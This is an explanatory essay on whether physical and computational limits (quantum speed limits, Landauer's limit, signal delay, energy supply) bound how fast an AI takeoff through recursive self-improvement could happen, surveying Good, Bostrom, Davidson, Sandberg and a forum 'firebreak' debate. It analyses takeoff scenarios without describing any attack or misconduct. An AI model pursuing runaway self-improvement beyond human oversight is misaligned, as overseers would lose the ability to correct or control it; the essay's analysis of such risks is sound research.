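# Physical and computational limits on how fast an AI system could act, and whether they bound takeoff speed

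## The question and the four durations it involves

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Guesses at how long it would take range from minutes to centuries. Physics is relevant because an AI system's operations use energy and give off heat, and no signal inside it can travel faster than light. Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from these limits.

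*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the physical limit on the speed of thought at tens of thousands of times the human rate, and possibly millions or billions. A year's thinking would take 32 seconds at a million times the human rate and 32 milliseconds at a billion times. These figures cover only the speed of thought, so they don't establish that a whole takeoff could be over in an instant.

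Other writers put more weight on the fact that limits exist. The Blaze's *God-tier AI* dismisses a fast takeoff as a fantasy because any improvement runs into physical limits, including the speed of light. Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* also argues from the physical reality of computation (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any cognitive task as well as a person). A forum post by a user called hippke, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Hippke thinks it 90% likely that no practical machine will get around this limit, and about 80% likely that intelligence grows less than in proportion to computing power, so that a few extra points of intelligence might take ten times the electricity. Hippke also argues that improvements in algorithms will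 run out at some point. Exponential improvement would then break down before it reached a singularity.

A commenter under the post replied that this shows only that growth stops somewhere. If an AI improved itself for one week, went through ten doublings beyond human intelligence (a factor of about a thousand) and then petered out, the commenter would call that a singularity without hesitation. The reply seems right, and it also works against The Blaze, because a limit on growth doesn't determine how quickly growth reaches it. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, notes that people have used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and whether physics rules one out depends on which meaning is intended.

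We also can't infer a fast takeoff just from the speed of a machine's operations or thoughts, because the things it might bring about don't necessarily happen at that speed.

### Operation, action, round, takeoff

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between four lengths of time.

The shortest duration is the time of one machine operation. A three-gigahertz processor begins a new cycle every third of a nanosecond (a nanosecond is a billionth of a second). Single components are faster still. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Anders Sandberg (2018) reports semiconductor and optical devices that switch in picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond).

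An action or decision takes far longer, from milliseconds to minutes. Sandberg's examples include an airbag control unit, which decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire the airbag, and automated share trading, where by 2010 a trade could take less than 10 milliseconds. A three-gigahertz processor completes thirty million cycles in 10 milliseconds. Language models are slower. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a thousand-token answer takes ten seconds at an illustrative rate of a hundred tokens a second. It may take minutes if the system also has to search for documents or run a program. Faster operations do not always shorten the action. Dedicated electronics could already make the airbag decision in time in the early 1970s, and according to Sandberg, later gains in computing speed have mostly gone into making the decision more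 sophisticated.

The next duration is the time taken by one round of self-improvement, from the current system to its improved successor. In each round, a person or an AI system must find an idea, write the code, try it out and check that the result is better. For a large model, the round usually includes a training run, the long computation that uses a large amount of data to set the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. A round currently takes from days, for a modest change to the software around a model, to months, for a new large model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this interval the generation time and describes it as a neglected parameter with a pivotal role.

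Sceptics' objections are often about this duration, even when they talk about takeoff as a whole. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it absurd that AI research could go from clearly below human level to obviously above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. The essay allows one partial exception, a human-level mind emulated on a computer and run much faster than real time. The objection is limited as evidence because it relies on projects carried out by people, while the dispute is about what happens when people no longer do the work. But since it concerns the length of a round, figures for transistor speed do not answer it.

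A takeoff is the longest of the four durations and the only one without an agreed present-day figure. It could consist of many rounds or very few. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Sandberg's impression of a workshop on the subject. He was struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement, even though they disagreed about it. Some expected it to be fast compared with the time societies need to adapt, so that the winner would take all, while others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge.

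### Why a fast operation need not mean a fast result

Two pairs of terms explain why nobody can get from the first duration to the fourth by simple multiplication.

Latency is the delay between starting an operation or sending a message and getting the result. Throughput is the amount of work finished per second, however long each piece takes. A lorry carrying a thousand 20-terabyte disks on a ten-hour drive moves more than half a terabyte per second on average, but the first byte arrives only after ten hours. A telephone line carries a word across the country in a fraction of a second, but at 64 kilobits per second it would take about 80,000 years to transmit the contents of the lorry.

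Published figures for AI hardware mostly measure throughput, the amount of work completed per second, rather than how long one operation takes. Manufacturers usually give a chip's speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip that manages 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second finishes about a million operations in each nanosecond by running many of them side by side, so each one takes much longer than a millionth of a nanosecond.

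Extra processors speed up a job only where it can be split into parallel work. In Sandberg's example, one processor needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers. With half a million processors, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the resulting pairs, and so on, until the total is ready after about twenty rounds. Predicting the paths of three bodies that pull on one another is mostly sequential work, because each step needs the positions from the step before, so extra machines cannot reduce the number of steps. Language models involve both kinds of work. A company can serve many users at the same time, but within a single answer the model usually needs each token before it can produce the next. A training run spreads each step over thousands of chips, but the steps still have to happen in order.

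The statistician I. J. Good, an early theorist of machine intelligence, thought in the 1960s that speed alone would probably not make a machine cleverer than any human. Organism.earth's collection of his quotations shows that he expected computers to have perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, but still thought such a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

### The feedback loop and its delay

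Good also supplied the idea that makes a very short takeoff conceivable. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a forerunner, Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and traces Good's own version back to 1959. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces the classic statement of the idea, from Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention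 people ever need to make.

Good described what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that are then better at developing the next ones. In his famous passage, he doesn't estimate how long the explosion would take or address the possibility that each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

How much the loop matters depends on how much of the work passes through it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on the speed of takeoff, explains the idea with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next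 one arrives sooner by a factor of 1.0005, which is too small to notice. If Google's products organised everything its employees did, a 10% improvement to all of them might make the employees close to 10% more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable.

Even a strong feedback loop runs no faster than its delays allow. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team brought to a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. He offers the pile as a simple first example and says he isn't arguing by analogy. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, so each round of fission left 0.06% more neutrons than the last, and doubling their number took ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 rounds.

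The neutron level in the pile doubled every two minutes, which works out to roughly a tenth of a second per round. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, are far quicker than that, but about 0.6% emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. Yudkowsky notes that if prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each doubling would have taken the same number of rounds, with the same gain per round, but would have come about 1,200 times sooner.

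The generation time (how long a round takes) differs from the doubling time (how long a quantity takes to double), and a small share of slow steps can determine how fast a process runs even when almost all its other steps are fast. Similarly, having to wait months for a training run can limit how fast an AI system progresses, however fast its transistors are.

### When the clock starts and stops

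The length of a takeoff also depends on what one counts as its beginning and its end. Bostrom measures it from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As *Superintelligence 6* reports, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. The reference pages of LessWrong, a discussion forum, use much the same start and end points but only two categories, a "hard" takeoff that takes minutes, days or months and a "soft" one that takes years or decades. A six-month takeoff would therefore be hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

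Tom Davidson measures a different period. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the AI copies needed to replace the people now doing the work. Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He reasons that AI might pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, and that by 50% the world might already be almost unrecognisable.

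Davidson measures the gap between the two points in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Software that gets the same result from a tenth of the operations raises effective compute tenfold. His best guess is that AI at the 100% mark would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI at the 20% mark, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. His simulations cross the gap in a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5.

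Those figures are for tasks across the whole economy. When Davidson counts only the tasks involved in developing software and hardware, the median rises to 4.3 years in the same model and scenario. AI research may well be easier to automate than most other work, so the measured period starts earlier, while progress is still comparatively slow. Davidson also considers measuring takeoff by economic growth, for instance by how long yearly growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. That would be easy to measure, but AI could become vastly more capable while bottlenecks elsewhere kept growth low.

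Davidson's three-year estimate covers a period that ends roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. For the period Bostrom has in mind, from human level to far beyond it, Davidson's best guess is less than a year. His main reason is that human-level AI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, at a time when the efficiency of that software was already doubling about once a year. Davidson's three years and a Bostrom-style takeoff of a few days therefore describe different periods. The remaining disagreement, between days and something under a year, is about how fast the rounds of improvement would follow one another once machines were doing the research.

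## Limits from energy, heat and matter, and whether they rule out a fast takeoff

How quickly the rounds could follow one another depends partly on how much computing a machine can do with its energy, which physics limits in two ways. The energy a machine holds at any moment limits how many times a second it can change state, and the energy it gives off as heat limits how much information it can erase. Both limits apply to any hardware, including kinds nobody has invented yet.

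### The energy a machine holds

A machine computes by passing from one state to another. Two quantum states are fully distinct, or orthogonal, if some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. In 1998, Margolus and Levitin's *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* gave a lower bound on the time a system needs to pass from one state to an orthogonal one. The bound depends only on the system's average energy *E*, measured from the lowest energy the system can have. Earlier results tied the minimum time to the spread of the system's energy. Because a system with a modest average energy can have an arbitrarily large spread, those results left open the possibility of arbitrarily quick changes.

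Their proof takes a few lines. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, and the part belonging to each level turns like a clock hand, at a rate proportional to its energy. Let p<sub>n</sub> be the probability of finding the system at the level with energy E<sub>n</sub>. The overlap between the starting state and the state after a time t is then

S(t) = Σ p<sub>n</sub> e<sup>−iE<sub>n</sub>t/ħ</sup>

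where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule seconds. The overlap starts at 1, and the two states are orthogonal when it reaches 0. For any x that isn't negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x to E<sub>n</sub>t/ħ and averaging over the levels gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ). The change therefore takes at least πħ/(2E) seconds, and a system can make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second.

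A system split equally between energies of 0 and 2E reaches this rate exactly, but it only alternates between two states. A system moving through a long series of new states, which is closer to what a computer does, can go only half as fast, or about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second per joule. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that reach the bound and finds that they are a restricted class.

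In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd uses the bound to work out the fastest possible laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc<sup>2</sup>, it holds 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, so the bound, 2E/(πħ), allows at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. Splitting the work among *N* logic gates that share the energy equally doesn't change the total, because each gate runs at 1/*N* of the speed.

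Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build this machine. To use all its energy for computing, it would have to convert all its matter into radiation, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations, and that even then about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun puts out. For ordinary matter, he estimates about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second, assuming each atomic nucleus in the kilogram stores one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons do the switching.

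A machine can also operate at the Margolus–Levitin bound and still be slow. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the bound allows for the energy involved in the flip, but that energy is tiny because nearly all the computer's energy is locked up in mass. Ordinary processors are far from the bound, which requires only 5 × 10<sup>−25</sup> joules to flip a bit in a third of a nanosecond, one cycle of a three-gigahertz chip.

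Two related limits are often cited alongside this one, though neither comes close to constraining a real computer. Hans Bremermann proposed the first, a maximum rate of computation, in 1962, and *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) lists it among the basic constraints on any computing system. It is usually quoted as mc<sup>2</sup>/h, where h is 2πħ, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for a kilogram. This is a quarter of Lloyd's figure, but it is less well supported. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and Margolus and Levitin point out that such bounds concern the communication of bits rather than changes of state. The second limit, Jacob Bekenstein's, applies to memory. It limits the information in a region of radius *R* holding energy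 *E* to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, or about 10<sup>42</sup> bits for a one-kilogram sphere with a volume of a litre. Lloyd's own estimate for his laptop is far lower, about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, and only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit.

### The energy a machine gives off

Heat is a much more practical problem, and erasing information unavoidably produces it. At the smallest scale, two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. Erasing a bit leaves the memory cell at 0 whether it started at 0 or 1, so, as Lloyd explains, the information about where it started has to go somewhere else. The computer can move it into another bit, but then it hasn't been erased. If it goes into the random motion of molecules instead, it raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At a temperature *T*, this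 means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

This is Landauer's limit, named after Rolf Landauer, who published the principle in 1961. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, so one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

Cooling the computer lowers *T* but doesn't help much on Earth, because a refrigerator has to do work to move the heat to warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator turns kT ln 2 of heat at the low temperature into kT ln 2 at the outside temperature, so the total energy used per bit is the same as without cooling. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), which is generally pessimistic about better hardware, makes this point about chips cooled to 0.015 kelvin.

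Reversible computing offers a way around the limit, because only operations that lose information have to give off kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed this, correcting John von Neumann's speculation in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off that much. NOT loses no information, because its output reveals its input, but AND loses some, because three of its four possible pairs of inputs give the output 0. A gate with three inputs and three outputs can compute AND without erasing anything. It passes two of the inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1, so when the third input starts at 0, the third output is the AND of the other two.

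In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run without erasing information. The machine records its intermediate steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, undoing the record instead of erasing it. It can draw energy from a store such as a battery and return it afterwards. Lloyd reports that electronic circuits built on this principle give off considerably less heat.

In practice, reversible computing only partly avoids Landauer's limit. A circuit approaches zero heat only as it runs more and more slowly, and storing the intermediate steps takes memory. Correcting errors means erasing them, which releases at least the heat Landauer's limit requires. A machine with finite memory that keeps learning must also eventually erase old information, and a quantum computer uses energy to reset its bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which proposes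 ways to measure how much learning and control a system gets from each joule, describes limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

Today's chips are far above these limits. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* puts the heat from today's best logic gates at typically 100,000 times the minimum. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) also puts the excess at many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Much of the difference arises because a transistor gate charges and discharges a small capacitance each time it switches. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a paper on chips for robots, treats that switching energy as a more realistic minimum than Landauer's, though it applies only to conventional transistors.

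### Why the two limits are hard to compare

The Margolus–Levitin and Landauer figures measure different things, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other. Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, a joule held inside a machine allows about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> changes of state per second for as long as the machine keeps it. Under Landauer's limit, a joule given off as heat allows a total of 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures, however long they take. To get a speed from Landauer's limit, you have to assume how much heat the machine can shed per second and how many bits it erases per operation.

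If Lloyd's one-kilogram machine erased one bit per operation and could shed a kilowatt of heat, Landauer's limit would allow it about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second, 27 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. If it could somehow shed a gigawatt, the difference would be 21 orders of magnitude. Landauer's limit wouldn't apply if the machine erased nothing. For anything like today's computers, heat is the more restrictive limit. A gate that flips in a third of a nanosecond and erases a bit each time has to give off almost 6,000 times as much energy as it needs to hold for the flip.

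### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the most useful estimate of how far away the limits are. They describe the paper as a rough research note, and most of its numbers are guesses to the nearest order of magnitude or worse. It considers three ways to increase effective compute: better software, more efficient chips, and more chips with the energy to run them.

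Their calculation for chips starts from 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8. They add a little for intermediate steps and round up to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. Chips in early 2025 achieved about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, so the ceiling is about three million times higher. They also cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that current chipmaking methods allow only about a 200-fold improvement, so the rest would need new technology.

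Chips have improved since then, but the gap is still large. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) cites Koomey's law, which says that computations per joule have doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. One more doubling by late 2026 would put chips at about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule and leave a gap of 6.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, closing the gap from the 2025 figure would take about 34 years.

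The assumed number of erasures matters more. Ten per FLOP is close to the minimum for irreversible arithmetic, but adding two 32-bit numbers with ordinary logic gates takes several hundred gate operations. If 400 of them each erased a bit, the ceiling would drop to just under 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per joule, leaving about five orders of magnitude for improvement.

The software estimate is larger and less certain. Davidson and his co-authors put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They compare it with a then-hypothetical model they call GPT-6, which they assume would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train. If the two kinds of computation are equally useful, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves five orders of magnitude of room for improvement. They add another 4 to 12 because the human brain is far from ideal. People spend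 little of their time in focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and they use the midpoint, 13.

Much of that total depends on the comparison with a human lifetime. It would fall by two orders of magnitude if AI could match people after a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and rise if 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP were not enough. The further 4 to 12 orders of magnitude come from unpublished work by Davidson, and nobody has a theory of the most efficient possible learner to check them against.

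By one estimate, AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

| Source of growth | Ceiling they assume | Room (orders of magnitude) |
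|---|---|---|
| Software | Learning far more efficient than a person's | about 13 |
| Chip efficiency | Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | about 6 |
| Energy on Earth | 300,000 times AI's present use | about 5 |
| Energy in space | A billion times more again | about 9 |

The total is 24 orders of magnitude without leaving Earth and 33 with all of the Sun's output. Davidson's best guess for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them was four orders of magnitude. Even if the software estimate is far too high, there is a lot of room beyond human level.

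Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings, which would take about 43 years at AI software's recent rate of roughly one doubling a year. AI researchers might achieve them much sooner, but Landauer's limit doesn't affect whether they would.

### The "firebreak" argument

One writer thinks that Landauer's limit does rule out a fast takeoff. In July 2022 a LessWrong user called Noosphere89 posted *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, which argues that AI will transform the world gradually. In the discussion below the post, Noosphere89 called Landauer's limit a "firebreak for fast-takeoff". The argument has three premises:

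1. Computers will remain irreversible for a long time, so Landauer's limit applies to them.
2. Large gains in intelligence need much more computing power, and therefore more energy.
3. Energy supply grows slowly, because someone has to build the physical equipment.

Noosphere89 concludes that a mildly superhuman AI could not become orders of magnitude more intelligent in minutes, hours or weeks, and that it would take years to gain a significant share of the world's economy and power. Noosphere89 still put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 30 to 60%.

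The premise that computers will stay irreversible is plausible for the coming years. Noosphere89 overstates it by claiming that quantum computers are the only known reversible computers, since engineers have built reversible circuits from ordinary electronics. But these circuits have not displaced conventional chips, and Noosphere89 doubts that they or quantum computers will be practical before 2100. Even if computers do stay irreversible, Landauer's limit doesn't hold back a machine that uses millions of times more energy than the limit requires.

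A commenter supported this objection with a deliberately silly calculation. If a kilogram can perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform 3 × 10<sup>75</sup>, about 57 orders of magnitude more than the best supercomputer at the time. The commenter argued that even another 20 orders of magnitude would surely change everything, and that a process that took hours instead of seconds would still be an explosion. Noosphere89 replied that this was the wrong limit, because the post was about irreversible computers, which are subject to Landauer's far stricter limit.

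The reply is fair, but the objection still holds after the correction. About 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight reach the Earth. A thousandth of that power, used at Davidson's ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, would let irreversible machines perform 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP per second. That is over 15 orders of magnitude more than the supercomputer in the commenter's comparison.

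Noosphere89's post says instead that computers are already approaching the limit, and that a 300-watt personal computer might eventually do perhaps ten times as much computation as a brain, but little more. This claim is part of a long-running argument about how efficient the brain is. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Another forum writer, jacob_cannell, thinks this misunderstands the limit. As quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post replying to him, he argues that a synapse does a kind of analogue multiplication, which needs orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a simple switch, and that moving signals uses most of the energy anyway.

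He may well be right about conventional hardware. Landauer's figure is the energy needed to erase one bit slowly and with no wiring, and a fast, reliable computer needs more. The remaining room to improve chips' energy efficiency would then be closer to Epoch's factor of 200 than to Davidson's three million. That would strengthen the firebreak argument considerably if better chips were the only way to get more from a fixed supply of energy.

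They aren't, which is why the premise that more intelligence needs more energy is the weakest of the three. Noosphere89 bases it on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2022. These curves show how a language model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computing power for training. The error falls slowly, because the part that training can remove is proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent is −0.05, halving that part takes about a million times as much computing power.

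Several commenters pointed out that such curves describe one way of training AI and are not laws of physics. A better design could have a better exponent. With an exponent of −0.1, halving the same error would take only about a thousand times as much computing power. Developers also train their models inefficiently, so better methods could get far more out of existing machines. Davidson's 13 orders of magnitude of software improvement would require no extra power. A fixed power supply would still limit how many experiments an AI could run to find better methods, which could slow the search considerably. But in that case the constraint is the computing power available for research, which depends on how efficient chips are at the time.

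The premise that energy supply grows slowly is the strongest. Roberts writes in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that a million of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers, each with eight AI chips, would draw as much power as New York City at its summer peak, not counting cooling. Even a very intelligent system could not build power stations and transmission lines overnight, which makes it hard to believe that a takeoff dependent on a great deal of new hardware could finish within a few days.

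That conclusion, however, depends on the energy that current computers need and the speed of construction, and almost not at all on Landauer's limit. If the limit were a million times lower, today's chips would use the same amount of energy and new power stations would take just as long to build. The argument gives good reason to doubt a fast takeoff driven by hardware, but very little reason to doubt one driven by software. Noosphere89 also concedes that people would accept running a machine at up to 5 kilowatts in exchange for one or two orders of magnitude more computation, and that this could lead to a singularity of the kind Vernor Vinge described, in which the future becomes unpredictable to humans.

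### Unlimited computing and distant ceilings

The limits matter more to people who imagine an AI with no bounds. Dan Roberts, a physicist turned AI researcher, had them in mind when he wrote his essay for the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He argues that people discussing extreme AI risk tend to ask what is logically possible and forget that an AI runs on physical machines.

Roberts's most vivid example is a pile of servers so large that it becomes a black hole. As the pile grows at constant density, its mass increases in proportion to the number of servers, but its radius increases only as the cube root of that number. A black hole's radius is proportional to its mass, so the radius of a black hole with the pile's mass eventually exceeds the radius of the pile. Using the size and weight of a DGX H100 server, he calculates that this happens at about 10<sup>37</sup> chips, with a total mass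 of well over a hundred million Suns. His calculation ignores the pressure inside the pile. Cold matter collapses into a black hole once its mass exceeds about three times the Sun's, so the true number would be below 10<sup>30</sup>.

Either number is vastly larger than the roughly 10,000 chips that trained GPT-4. Roberts asks whether anything people expect or fear from AI would be impossible with 10<sup>36</sup> chips but possible with 10<sup>37</sup>, and gives no example. Money would run out much sooner. When he wrote, a computer able to train a leading model cost about $100 million. He estimated that if each generation cost ten times as much as the last, the price would reach the output of the entire world economy about five generations after a $1 billion machine.

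Roberts concludes that the physical limits probably do not matter in practice if AI is a technology, even the most transformative one ever, but probably do if one thinks of it as an infinitely powerful god. He says correctly of recursive self-improvement that "This cycle will stop", but he doesn't claim that it would stop anywhere near human level. Resch (2023), in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, similarly argues from Lloyd's figures that if intelligence depends on computation and memory, then limits on those imply some limit on intelligence. This too leaves open where the limit lies.

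Toby Walsh and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists, have argued over that question. Walsh expects AI to surpass humans but doubts that it will improve itself at an exponential rate. One of his six arguments is that any thinking machine must obey physical laws, such as the speed of light and the uncertainty principle. He grants that these probably limit machines much less than biology limits brains. More interestingly, he suggests that intelligence may have limits of its own, which emerge from its complexity rather than from physics. He compares them to Dunbar's number, the observation that humans can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, or that the limit must be far above us.

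Yampolskiy made much the same case in an earlier paper, citing Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies that the limits may be so far away that they would have no effect on what looks to us like an intelligence explosion. The figures above support him on the physical limits. He also suggests that the constants of physics might change over time, but this is a much weaker point, because nothing suggests that they would change in a useful direction or fast enough to matter. His reply doesn't deal with Walsh's limits from complexity, because nobody has measured such a limit for intelligence and we can't tell how far away it is.

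The two also disagree about diminishing returns, which could impose a ceiling even without physical limits. Walsh gives the example of an AI that improves itself forever, but by half as much each time, and so never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that gains can shrink without the total levelling off, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. He is right about the mathematics, but the sum grows so slowly that it is a poor example for defending an explosion. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so an AI that improved in this way would need more than 12,000 rounds to become ten times as intelligent as it was after the first.

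Walsh's last argument is that extra computing power would help little with some problems. There are problems that no computer can solve, and for many others the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If checking every combination of yes-or-no choices is the only way to find an answer, each additional choice doubles the work. An increase of 33 orders of magnitude, Davidson's largest total, would then allow only about 110 more choices. Walsh admits that AI systems usually get by with shortcuts that work well enough, though he expects even those to fail on some problems. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence does not have to solve impossible problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

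## Signal delay and work that must be done in sequence

The speed of light limits how soon one part of a machine can use another part's results. Energy and heat also limit how much the machine can compute, but adding energy doesn't shorten the minimum signal delay.

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 metres in a microsecond. It covers about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a three-gigahertz chip. Signals in real equipment are slower, by about a third in glass fibre and by much more in the thin wires of a chip. The table gives one-way delays, assuming that signals travel at a tenth of the speed of light on the chip and at the speed of light in glass fibre everywhere else.

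| Distance | Light in a vacuum | Chip wire or glass fibre | Cycles of a 3 GHz chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 3 |
| Across a data centre (300 m) | 1 microsecond | 1.5 microseconds | 4,500 |
| Across a continent (4,000 km) | 13 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 60 million |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 300 million |

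Actual delays are longer, because cables don't run straight and the switches along the way take time too.

### Size against speed

A machine can't act on information from all its parts until signals from the farthest part have arrived. In a spherical machine of radius *R*, a signal needs at least 2*R*/*c* seconds to travel between opposite sides, where *c* is the speed of light. If all the parts must exchange results within every cycle of length *t*, the radius can be at most *ct*/2, or *ct*/4 if each part has to send a request and wait for the reply.

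Sandberg worked out what this means for "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers, in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) and a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* With a cycle of one nanosecond, a machine whose parts all stay in step can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres. A machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly smaller than the Earth, could run at only about 25 cycles per second.

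How much a signal delay matters depends on how fast the system works locally. Sandberg's 1999 paper therefore divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time of one local processing step. For the human brain the ratio is about 1, since the brain is roughly 10 centimetres across, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond. For the microprocessors of 1999 he put it between 0.001 and 0.01, and the blog post gives 0.3. When the ratio is far above 1, the parts either spend most of their time waiting or carry on without each other's latest results.

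Sandberg also estimates how far a mind could spread out before signal delays began to slow it down. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a similar mind running as software at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres. The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind runs faster, to 30 metres at a million times human speed and 3 centimetres at a billion times.

Making a machine smaller also reduces its total computing power. Suppose its components are packed at a fixed density and each performs one operation per cycle. To run ten times faster and keep its components synchronized, the machine must have a tenth of the radius, which leaves room for a thousandth of the components. Each component works ten times faster, so the whole machine does a hundredth as many operations per second.

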